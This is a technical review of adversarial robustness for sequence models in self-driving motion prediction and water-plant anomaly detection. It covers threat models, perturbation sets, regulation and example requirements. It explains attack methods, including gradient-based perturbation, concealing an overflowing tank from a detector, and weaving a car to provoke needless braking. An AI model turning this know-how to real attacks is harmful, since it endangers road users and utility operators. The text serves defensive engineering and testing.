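# Adversarial robustness of sequence models in autonomous vehicles and infrastructure control

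## How sequence models work inside vehicles and plants

A sequence model is a neural network whose output depends on an ordered series of inputs. Self-driving cars use sequence models to predict where nearby road users will be in a few seconds, and waterworks, power stations and factories use them to monitor sensor readings for signs of a fault or an attack. In both settings, the model must produce its output by a deadline because a planner, a controller or a human operator acts on it. The model's adversarial robustness is the extent to which its output stays correct when someone has deliberately altered the input to cause an error. Much of the early work on adversarial robustness concerned classifiers of still images. In a series of measurements, unlike a single image, one altered value can affect many later outputs, partly because the model retains information about past inputs and partly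 because its outputs change the physical system that it measures.

### A motion predictor and a plant detector

In a self-driving car, perception software turns sensor signals into a list of tracked objects, planning software chooses a path, and control software steers and brakes. A motion predictor gives the planner the likely future positions of other road users. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes the predictor as a function that runs at every time frame. It takes the last $L_I$ recorded states of each object (coordinates, and in some models heading, velocity or a map) and returns the next $L_O$ positions. Many predictors return several candidate paths with a probability for each, since a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight.

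A forecast's speed matters as well as its accuracy. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that its predictor takes 33 milliseconds for 16 road users and 57 milliseconds for 64 on a single graphics card. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) notes that a car at 50 km/h covers about 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a forecast that is a few centimetres more accurate but arrives later may be no improvement on the road.

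In a water plant, sensors report levels, flows and pressures to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run the control program and command the pumps and valves. The PLCs send readings and actuator states to a supervisory system (SCADA), and an anomaly detector reads the copy that arrives there. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) uses WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore, and BATADAL, a simulated water network. Another much-used testbed, SWaT, treats water in six stages. *PhaseNet++* (2026) reports that its recordings cover seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. *SRLR* (2025) lists 495,000 training samples and 449,919 test samples from 51 sensors and actuators, with about 12 per cent of the test samples recorded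 during attacks.

| Data | Input | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 (US cities) | 50 positions per road user (5 s) | 60 positions (6 s) | 10 per second |
| nuScenes (urban) | 4 positions (2 s) | 12 positions (6 s) | 2 per second |
| NGSIM (highway) | 15 positions (3 s) | 25 positions (5 s) | 5 per second |
| Apolloscape (urban) | 6 positions (3 s) | 6 positions (3 s) | 2 per second |
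| WADI (water testbed) | 82 sensors | "safe" or "under attack" | 1 per second |
| BATADAL (simulated network) | 43 sensors | "safe" or "under attack" | 1 per 15 minutes |

Engineers usually train the detector on normal operation alone, since normal data are plentiful and recorded attacks are scarce. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, for instance, dropped seven SWaT channels that never changed, kept 44, and fed one of their detectors windows of 30 consecutive readings. That detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Other detectors forecast the next reading instead. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write both kinds as one pipeline:

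$$\hat{y}_t = F(X_t), \qquad r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad s_t = g(r_{1:t}), \qquad \text{alarm if } s_t > \tau$$

Here $X_t$ is the recent window of readings, $\hat{y}_t$ the model's reconstruction or forecast, $r_t$ the residual (the gap between the actual reading and $\hat{y}_t$), $s_t$ a single score and $\tau$ a threshold. In the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked, the score is the mean of the squared residuals. Suppose three scaled sensors read 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and the model reconstructs 0.48, 0.21 and 0.60. The squared residuals are 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.0135, nearly all of it from the third sensor. If the threshold were 0.01, the detector would raise an alarm. The detector's actual threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training set. To suppress brief spikes, the detector also averages the score over the last 60 seconds in WADI and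 the last 45 minutes in BATADAL.

### What each kind of model carries from step to step

A plain recurrent network keeps one vector of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and rewrites it at every step:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ weights the new reading $x_t$, the matrix $U$ weights the previous state, $b$ is a constant offset, and the tanh function squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Everything the network retains about the past has to fit into $h_{t-1}$. Each step therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the stream has run, about 9,300 multiplications with 82 sensors and 64 hidden numbers. The drawback is that the same matrix $U$ acts on the state at every step, so it affects whether old errors fade as well as whether old evidence does. If $U$ were the single number 0.5, a disturbance of 0.1 in the state would shrink to roughly 0.05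 after one step and 0.025 after two. With larger weights, the disturbance can persist or grow.

Gated networks let the data decide how much to keep. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$. In the form given by Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

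where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1, and the network computes them, like the candidate values $\tilde{c}_t$, from the current input and the previous hidden state. A forget gate near 1 preserves an old value almost unchanged; near 0, it erases it. This takes about four times the arithmetic of the plain network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges the two vectors into one and manages with two gates, at about three times. All three predictors that Zhang and colleagues attacked contain LSTM or GRU layers. The gates have a price in verification too, since products of two curved functions are hard to bound when one tries to certify the network.

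A transformer carries no summary. It stores two vectors for every past step, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and at step $t$ it compares a query vector $q_t$ with all the stored keys:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

The weights $a_{tj}$ add up to 1, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Any earlier step can affect the output directly, rather than through a long chain of updates. But the store grows with every step, and the total number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the length, from 1,275 for 50 positions to about 3.7 billion for a day of readings taken every second. Motion predictors avoid most of this storage and computation because their histories are short. In SHARP, attention runs first over the time steps of each road user and then across all road users and lane segments near the car, so a crowded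 junction can require more computation than a long history. A model that predicts future positions one at a time takes longer for longer forecasts. *EdgeVTP* (2026), a predictor for roadside computers, avoids this by producing the whole path in one pass.

State-space models return to a state of fixed size, with an update simple enough to compute quickly. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the version used in the earlier Mamba-2 model as

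$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the influence of past inputs fades. At a constant 0.9, about 35 per cent of an input's contribution remains after ten steps, compared with about 0.1 per cent at 0.5. Because the model computes $\alpha_t$ from the current input, a falsified reading can both add a wrong number and change how much of the earlier, true data the model keeps. The same is true of the forget gate in an LSTM.

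State-space models save memory on long inputs because they overwrite their state in place, whereas a transformer adds to its store at each step, as *Asymmetric Virtual Memory Paging for Hybrid Mamba-Transformer Inference* (2026) explains. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) reports that a state-space language model used a constant 6.8 milliseconds per step and 7.5 gigabytes of memory between 64,000 and 256,000 tokens of text. Those lengths are far beyond 50 positions or 30 sensor readings, so the result is more relevant to a detector that keeps days of history than to a motion predictor. Fixed-size states also have known weaknesses. Lahoti and colleagues note that earlier linear models fail to track simple facts such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A model would need to track the same kind of fact to tell whether a valve is open when each pulse toggles it. Their own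 model addresses this by using complex numbers in the update, and it nearly solves arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

### The control loop around the model

A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring, computing and acting. If $s_t$ is the true state of the road or plant, $x_t$ the measurement and $u_t$ the action, then

$$x_t = \text{measure}(s_t), \qquad u_t = \text{control}(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{physics}(s_t, u_t)$$

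In a feedback loop, one faulty reading can affect the system even after the readings return to normal. For example, a controller might keep a tank's level at 1.00 metre by correcting half of the measured gap at every step. If the tank is exactly at target and one faulty reading gives 0.80 metres, the controller adds 0.10 and the true level rises to 1.10. Even if every later reading is correct, the level passes through 1.05 and 1.025 on its way back to target. The error dies out because this loop is stable, but a slower sensor or a stronger correction could make the level oscillate.

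On the road, the feedback loop includes other people. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a car drives straight ahead with small, deliberate deviations in its path, and a self-driving car's predictor wrongly forecasts a lane change, so the self-driving car brakes to make room. On a highway, this can cause a rear-end collision. After the car brakes, the predictor receives a scene that its own error helped create.

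Errors also persist inside the software. A wrong position stays in a five-second history for five seconds, and a false sensor value appears in 30 successive windows of 30 readings. Some predictors also reuse their own earlier output. A streaming predictor takes the encoded scene and forecasts from the previous step as inputs to the next, which makes successive forecasts more consistent but also lets mistakes carry over. This reuse can also make a model's accuracy depend on how long it has been running. When Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues ran an earlier streaming model, DeMo, for one pass instead of its standard three, the endpoint error of its best forecast rose from 1.19 to 1.78 metres on Argoverse 2. Part of the increase comes from the shorter history, but the error of SHARP, which was trained for varying history lengths, rose only from 1.20 to 1.44 metres under the same change.

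The plant detector is outside the control loop, since the PLCs control the process whether or not it raises an alarm. It becomes part of the loop when an operator shuts down a pump because of an alarm, or leaves a pump running because there was none. A detector that keeps updating its model of normal behaviour also has an internal feedback loop. Shi and colleagues warn that during a long attack, these updates can cause the detector to classify the attacked state as normal.

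### Deliberate changes and unfamiliar conditions

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the model err. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each input number affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge, but the term can refer to attackers of very different strength. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker submit trial inputs to the predictor and see its answers. Erba and colleagues rule out such queries for a plant because they could set off the alarm. Their attacker knows only that the detector relies on deep learning.

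The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the allowed change that makes the model's loss $L$, a measure of its error, as large as possible. With $x$ the original input, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters, each iteration computes

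$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each of its components. The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest allowed input.

A toy predictor takes two sideways positions of a car, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in metres from the lane centre, and extends the drift between them to forecast the next position as $2x_2 - x_1$. If the input is (0.20, 0.30) and the true next position is 0.35, the forecast is 0.40, an error of 5 centimetres. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is (−0.10, +0.20), so its signs are (−, +). A step of 0.08 in the direction of these signs gives (0.12, 0.38). If the attacker may move each position by at most 0.05, projection brings this back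 to (0.15, 0.35). The forecast is now 0.55, so moving each position by 5 centimetres has quadrupled the error to 20 centimetres. The attack works by changing the apparent drift, which exists only across time steps.

A real attack repeats the step many times, often from several random starting points. Against a detector, the attacker usually wants a small reconstruction error that hides a real anomaly, so each step aims to reduce the error instead of increasing it. On image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different starting points ended at similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, but conceded that isolated inputs with higher loss might exist. Withstanding the search therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust to every allowed input, which requires a certificate.

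Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, can occur without an attacker. Pumps wear, operators change settings, and cars enter cities where people drive differently. Shi and colleagues measured its effect on five detectors using SWaT. They converted the detectors' residuals to a common distance from normal and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of normal training readings exceeded it. During later normal operation, four detectors exceeded their thresholds 78 to 80 per cent of the time, and the fifth did so 1.3 per cent of the time. All five were tested on the same plant, so the choice of model evidently matters, but the measurement does not identify what had changed in the process.

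### Measuring forecasts and alarms

Motion predictors are usually evaluated by their average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast, and their final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last position. If a forecast of three positions misses by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 metres, the ADE is 0.8 metres and the FDE is 1.5 metres.

When a model returns several candidate paths, benchmarks often score only the one that turned out closest. On the standard Argoverse 2 validation task, SHARP has an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.64 metres for the best of six paths and 1.57 metres for the path it rated most probable. A planner has to act before it is clear which path is best, so the smaller figure understates the error in the forecast it uses. Neither figure shows the direction of the error. Two metres too far along an empty lane may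 be harmless, but two metres sideways puts the car in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure sideways and lengthwise error separately, and they expect the planner's decision to change at half a lane width (about 1.85 metres).

For a detector, recall is the share of attacked readings that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that it flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

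$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of attacked readings that the detector flags and misses, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of normal readings that it flags and passes. A detector that flags 68 of 100 attacked readings and 10 of 1,000 normal ones has a recall of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the rates that Erba and colleagues obtained on WADI before any attempt at concealment. At one reading per second, this false-alarm rate means about 860 flagged seconds in a normal day, though many of them may cluster into a few longer alarms. BATADAL has one reading every 15 minutes, so the same rate means about one flagged reading a day.

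Published figures for detectors also depend on what counts as a correct detection. Ozbek and colleagues label a 30-step window as attacked if any step in it was, so a miss by their detector is not equivalent to a miss by one that judges each reading separately. Many papers apply "point adjustment", which credits a detector with catching an entire attack if it flags any moment of it. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that this inflates results, and they do not use it. The same detector could have a recall of 0.9 with point adjustment and 0.6 without it.

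## Setting the requirement: deadline, threat, property and rules

Engineers can test whether a model is robust only after someone has specified how quickly it must answer, who might alter its inputs, and what must stay true when they do. An example in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies for operators of plants and utilities, illustrates the difficulty. It describes a hypothetical system that predicts generator failures. One requirement limits the system's use of network bandwidth to 80 per cent, which an engineer can measure. Another is that false alarms be rare, which engineers could interpret differently unless someone sets a number per week.

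### From a deadline to a distance

The sampling period $T$ is the time between one measurement and the next. The total delay $\tau$ runs from an event in the world to the moment when the brakes or valves respond to it, and at speed $v$ a car covers the distance $d$ in that time:

$$\tau = T + t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{act}}, \qquad d = v\,\tau$$

The whole sampling period counts towards the delay, because another car may swerve just after a measurement. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a vehicle travels 3 metres during a 100-millisecond delay.

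Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second takes a measurement ten times a second, so an event can wait up to 100 milliseconds to be measured. The car then needs 40 milliseconds to turn sensor signals into tracked objects, 50 to plan and 100 for the brakes to take hold. The predictor SHARP adds 57 milliseconds with 64 road users in view. The total delay is up to 347 milliseconds, in which the car travels 10.4 metres. With only 16 road users, SHARP runs faster and the distance falls by 0.7 metres. Measuring twice as often would cut it by 1.5 metres, if the software could keep up.

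Published running times are usually typical values, but a deadline applies to the worst case. At ten frames a second, a model that is late once in a thousand frames is late every 100 seconds. If a model always takes 120 milliseconds per frame and frames arrive every 100, it falls another 20 milliseconds behind with each frame. After 50 frames its forecasts are a second late, unless the software drops frames. The requirement therefore needs to specify a worst-case computing time and what the planner does when a forecast is late. An attacker may choose inputs that lengthen the computation, so the worst case has to include those.

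In a plant, the deadline depends on the physical process. If a tank with a surface of 20 square metres gains 10 litres a second more than it loses, its level rises by 3 centimetres a minute. With 60 centimetres to spare, it overflows after 20 minutes. If an operator needs 10 minutes to investigate an alarm and the valve takes 2 minutes to close, the detector has 8 minutes to raise the alarm. A detector that averages its score over 60 seconds, as the one on the WADI testbed does, can meet that deadline, but one that receives a reading every 15 minutes may receive none in that time. CISA notes that timing requirements vary greatly between sectors and matter more when the model takes part in control.

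### Who can change what

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, which inputs the attacker can change and by how much, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. It should also define what the attacker cannot do, because a test without these limits will always find a failure.

| Item | Motion predictor | Plant detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Driver of one nearby car | Intruder in the plant's network |
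| Aim | Make the self-driving car brake or swerve without cause | Keep the alarm silent while a pump overfills a tank |
| Knowledge | Assumed complete | Assumed complete |
| Can change | Their own car's path, from now on | Up to $k$ of $n$ readings on the way to the supervisory system |
| Limits | Tyre grip, engine, road | Whatever other checks would reject |
| Cannot change | Other cars' paths, past positions, the software | The other $n-k$ readings, past records, the detector |

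A requirement is safer if it assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, though this is pessimistic. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, leave white-box attacks out of their survey of attacks because they consider them less realistic against working systems. But a model that gives the right answer for every input the attacker can produce does so whatever the attacker knows, and a design that is secret today may leak during the twenty years a plant runs. The argument for assuming a weaker attacker is that defending against one with complete knowledge may make the model less accurate in normal operation.

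The rule against changing the past matters more for sequence models than for image classifiers. Each position stays in the history for several seconds, so it appears in many successive inputs. A tester who alters each input separately lets the driver change where the car was three seconds ago, which is impossible on the road. The attacker must choose one path and keep its positions fixed as they move through the history.

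For the plant, $k$ alone does not specify which sensors the intruder controls. There are 88,560 ways to choose three of WADI's 82 sensors and about 27 million ways to choose five. The plant's wiring narrows the choice, since an intruder who takes over one PLC gains every sensor that reports to it. The effect of the attack also depends on where the false values enter. The PLCs still control the process with true readings if the intruder alters only the copy that goes to the supervisory system. If the intruder alters the signal at the sensor, the PLC acts on the false value and the physical process starts to change as well.

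Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, classify attacks on a car's vision by whether they target the data, the model or the input. Both threat models in the table cover only attacks on the input. They exclude attackers who add false examples to the training data, and the requirement should state this exclusion.

Natural faults need a separate statement, because probability works differently for them. If each sensor has a one in a thousand chance of reading wrongly on a given day and faults are independent, three particular sensors fail together once in a billion days. (Real faults often share a cause, such as a power cut, so the true figure is higher.) An intruder who controls the PLC can falsify all three whenever it suits. Noruzoliaee and Nazari (2025), in *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)*,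 draw the same line between natural hazards, whose patterns are stable enough to estimate from historical data, and adversaries who adapt. With $\phi$ for the property that has to hold, $D$ for the conditions expected in use, $\varepsilon$ for a tolerated failure rate and $\mathcal{S}(x)$ for the inputs that the attacker can produce from $x$, the two statements are

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\phi(x)\ \text{fails}\right] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi(x')\ \text{holds for every } x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)$$

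An engineer can estimate the probability on the left from a random sample. The statement on the right contains no probability, so a single counterexample disproves it, and random trials cannot prove it however many are run.

### Choosing the perturbation set

The set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the perturbation set. Much research borrows its form from image classification and allows each input value to change by at most the same amount $\epsilon$. For a series of measurements, this set wrongly includes some perturbations and wrongly omits others.

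A fixed bound on each recorded value allows inputs that cannot occur. Suppose a tester may shift each recorded position of a car by up to 5 centimetres, and shifts successive positions left, right and left again. At ten positions a second, this path requires a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice gravity and more than ordinary tyres can supply. With a bound of half a metre, the required acceleration is 200 m/s². In the water tank, a bound of 5 centimetres lets the reported level jump by 10 centimetres in one second. That would require a surplus of 2,000 litres a second, but the tank's real surplus is 10 litres a second.

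The same set leaves out inputs that occur every day. A driver can drift a metre sideways over three seconds with an acceleration of less than half a metre per second squared, and a half-metre bound excludes this. Small timing differences can also produce large position differences. If a car at 15 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² and starts half a second earlier than it did in the recording, then two seconds after it starts braking it is 2.6 metres behind its recorded position, although any observer would call the two manoeuvres the same. A time-warping distance, which compares two series after stretching or shifting them in time, would treat them as close. In a plant, an intruder who replays yesterday's readings from one sensor sends ordinary values that may differ from the truth by half the sensor's range. A bound of 0.05 also excludes any change to a valve state, which is either 0 or 1.

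Equal bounds survive because they are simple and because most certification methods accept them. They also have a sound use. If the box of allowed changes is large enough to contain every plausible input, a model that passes on the whole box passes on the plausible inputs as well. For the drifting driver, however, the box would need a half-width of a metre, and by then it holds so many impossible zigzags that a good predictor would probably fail on one of them. The alternative for the car is to allow only trajectories that a real vehicle could drive. For the plant, one can write

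$$\mathcal{S}_k(x) = \left\{x' :\ x'_{i,t} = x_{i,t}\ \text{for } i \notin K,\ \ |K| \le k,\ \ l_i \le x'_{i,t} \le u_i,\ \ |x'_{i,t} - x'_{i,t-1}| \le r_i \right\}$$

where $K$ is the group of sensors under the intruder's control, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of sensor $i$'s range, and $r_i$ is the largest change it can show in one step. Wang and colleagues give the example of an acid tank, where the attacker must know the maximum level in order not to report more than the tank can hold.

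Physics limits the paths the driver can use but not the numbers the intruder can send. The driver's car has to follow the path, so an impossible path can reach the predictor only through a tracking error. The intruder can report a false level of 40 metres, and the only obstacle is that somebody would notice. A tester may leave such values out only if the plant has a check that rejects them, and the requirement should name that check. If an engineer later removes it, the test results no longer apply.

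### Output, decision and outcome

A property can apply to the model's output, the decision based on it, or the physical outcome. For the car, these properties might be a limit on the forecast's sideways error, a limit on needless braking, and no collision. For the plant, they might be an anomaly score above the threshold, an alarm that reaches an operator by a set deadline, and a tank that does not overflow.

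Most published robustness figures concern the model's output, which is the easiest thing to test and to attack with gradients. These figures can understate or overstate the effect of an attack on driving. For example, a planner might brake when a neighbouring car is forecast to come within 0.3 metres of the lane line. An attack that changes the forecast from 0.4 metres to 0.2 would then make the car brake, although the 20-centimetre error is far below the half lane width that Zhang and colleagues use as their threshold. A much larger error along an empty lane may not affect the car's behaviour.

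The planner's decision doesn't determine the outcome either. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, slowing from 30 m/s to 24 m/s, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10.5 metres. With the same forecast and the same decision, a driver who was following at 10 metres hits the car, while one who was following at 20 metres only gets a fright.

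Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, point out that perception errors pass into planning and control with little human oversight, and that static benchmarks rarely capture the consequences. Outputs deserve testing as well as outcomes. A closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs drive the vehicle or plant, covers few situations for the effort, and its result depends on how the simulator's other drivers behave. Output tests can search thousands of inputs in the same time, and nearly all certificates are about outputs. It is useful to derive the output limit from the outcome, so that someone can explain why the limit is 20 centimetres and not two metres.

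### What standards and regulators ask for

Rules for automated vehicles increasingly rest on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A safety case consists of claims, arguments that link a claim to narrower ones, and evidence for the narrowest. A top claim might be that other drivers' manoeuvres do not create unreasonable risk on a given motorway. The argument could divide this into claims that the threat model covers the manoeuvres possible there, that the planner does not brake hard for any of them, and that a simpler controller takes over when a forecast is late. Test logs, certificates and timing measurements would support the second and third. The first rests largely on judgement, and an assessor should examine it closely, because even flawless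 evidence about the wrong set of perturbations would not support the top claim.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is built around such a case. It lists topics that the developer has to address but sets no pass mark for the vehicle. The United Nations has now taken a similar approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation takes two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries with other systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The US regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for comments on the draft of Global Technical Regulation 26, including how it might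 relate to future domestic rules.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before adoption, adds that the system must include cybersecurity capabilities and safe fallback strategies. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives January 2027 as the effective date and quotes a requirement for "reasonable coverage" of the vehicle's operating conditions, with metrics and targets that the manufacturer must define. Foretellix sells software for meeting the regulation, so it has an interest in strict readings. Coverage must include nominal, critical and failure situations.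 A driver weaving to provoke braking could count as a critical situation, but deliberate manipulation is not a separate category. Guidance on what evidence suffices was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) listed it for the September session.

Two ISO documents deal with failures that occur without an attacker. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, and it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, extends this kind of analysis to AI components in road vehicles, and leaves the developer to derive robustness requirements and choose how to test them. UN Regulation 155 addresses attacks by requiring manufacturers to run an audited cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type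 and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of their security measures. Its annex of threats concerns servers, communication channels, software updates, external connections and stored data. An attacker who misleads an autonomous vehicle only by weaving in a nearby car uses none of these, so the attack may fall outside both the regulation and the ISO documents, even though ISO 21448 covers the same weaving when it is not malicious.

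Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It also requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning in use, which would include a detector that updates its baseline for normal behaviour during an attack. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

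Article 15 applies less clearly to the two running examples. The Act's list includes safety components in water supply, and its recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example but exclude components used only for cybersecurity. The Act therefore probably covers a detector that monitors for both leaks and intruders, but probably not one that monitors only for intruders, which attackers are more likely to try to hide from. Cars come under vehicle approval law instead, including the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) on fully automated vehicles. The Act requires the Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes future rules of that kind, so neither date binds a carmaker directly.

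The most practical text for plants is the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners. It advises operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, attack their own systems regularly, test systems on separate equipment before using them in production, and set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems. It also warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial control.

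| Text | Force | Deliberately altered inputs | Who chooses the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Cyber threats excluded | Developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Under robustness, with no fixed test | Developer |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Part of the developer's argument | Developer |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | Attacks on vehicle electronics and data | Manufacturer, subject to the authority |
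| UN Regulation 185 | Binding where adopted, from January 2027 | Cybersecurity in general | Manufacturer, subject to the authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Named, "where appropriate" | Provider |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Named, as part of the threat model | Operator |

None of these texts specifies a perturbation set, an attack method or a pass mark for a motion predictor or an anomaly detector. A developer can comply with all of them after a weak test if the assessor accepts it, so the requirement itself has to specify these details.

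### Two completed requirements

The figures below are illustrative and follow from the examples above. For the motion predictor:

> On dry motorways, at up to 30 m/s and with up to 64 road users in view, the predictor returns every forecast within 60 milliseconds. After one late forecast the planner reuses the previous one, and after two in a row the fallback takes over. One other driver, who knows the model fully, may drive in any way that keeps their car in its own lane and its acceleration below 3 m/s². For every such path, the forecast places that car no more than 20 centimetres closer to the self-driving car's lane than it actually comes. The forecast also does not make the planner brake harder than 3 m/s², and a simulated car following one second behind does not collide. In ordinary traffic, including in cities absent from the training data, the self-driving car brakes hard needlessly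 at most once in 10,000 kilometres. When another car does cut in, the planner starts to brake no more than 100 milliseconds later than it did without the defence.

The requirement needs its last sentence because a predictor that never forecasts a lane change would satisfy much of the rest. A delay of 100 milliseconds loses 3 metres, and the developer has to decide whether protection against a rare attacker is worth losing that distance in every genuine cut-in. The requirement permits gentle braking because slowing down beside an erratic driver is sensible. Proving that the requirement holds "for every such path" requires a certificate. If the developer has only searched for bad paths, the safety case should describe the search and claim only that it found none.

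For the plant detector:

> The detector receives 82 readings a second and updates its score within one second. An intruder with full knowledge of the detector may replace up to three readings from a single PLC with any values that pass the plant's range-and-rate check, but only in the copy sent to the supervisory system. If a pump overfills the tank by 10 litres a second while the intruder hides it, the score crosses the threshold within 7 minutes and the operator sees an alarm within 8. The tank level stays below the rim in a simulation of this attack where the operator takes 10 minutes to respond and the valve takes 2. Normal operation, including the first year after training, produces at most one false alarm a week.

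Even one false alarm a week means 52 a year, so operators at a plant that suffers one real attack a year would learn to expect any alarm to be false. CISA asks operators to make this comparison between false alarms and the base rate of true ones. The requirement may also be impossible to meet. If the three falsified readings are the only ones that depend on the tank's level, the other 79 are the same whether or not the tank is filling, and no detector can distinguish the two cases. The plant would then need another sensor, on a different PLC.

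## Testing a motion predictor against another driver's movements

The example requirement for the motion predictor covers every path that one nearby driver could take. Nobody can try them all, so testers usually use software to search for paths that the predictor forecasts badly. The software starts from a recorded drive and alters the other car's path step by step to make the forecast as wrong as possible, within limits meant to keep the path drivable. But the search can produce paths that no car could follow, or count a correct forecast as an error, and much of the research since 2022 has dealt with these two problems.

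### A search for the worst path

Zhang and colleagues published the founding study in 2022. They add a change $\delta$ to the recorded positions of one car and choose it to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{L_P}\sum_{t=1}^{L_P} f\big(P_t(\delta),\,F_t\big)$$

where $P_t(\delta)$ is the forecast from the altered history at frame $t$, $F_t$ is the path that the car went on to take in the recording, and $L_P$ is the number of successive forecasts that the attacker wants to spoil. The function $f$ is one of six error measures: the ADE, the FDE, and the average deviation to the left, right, front or rear. If a forecast lies 1 metre ahead of the true position and 2 metres to its left, the leftward deviation is 2 metres and the rightward deviation is −2. An attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left can therefore maximise the leftward measure alone.

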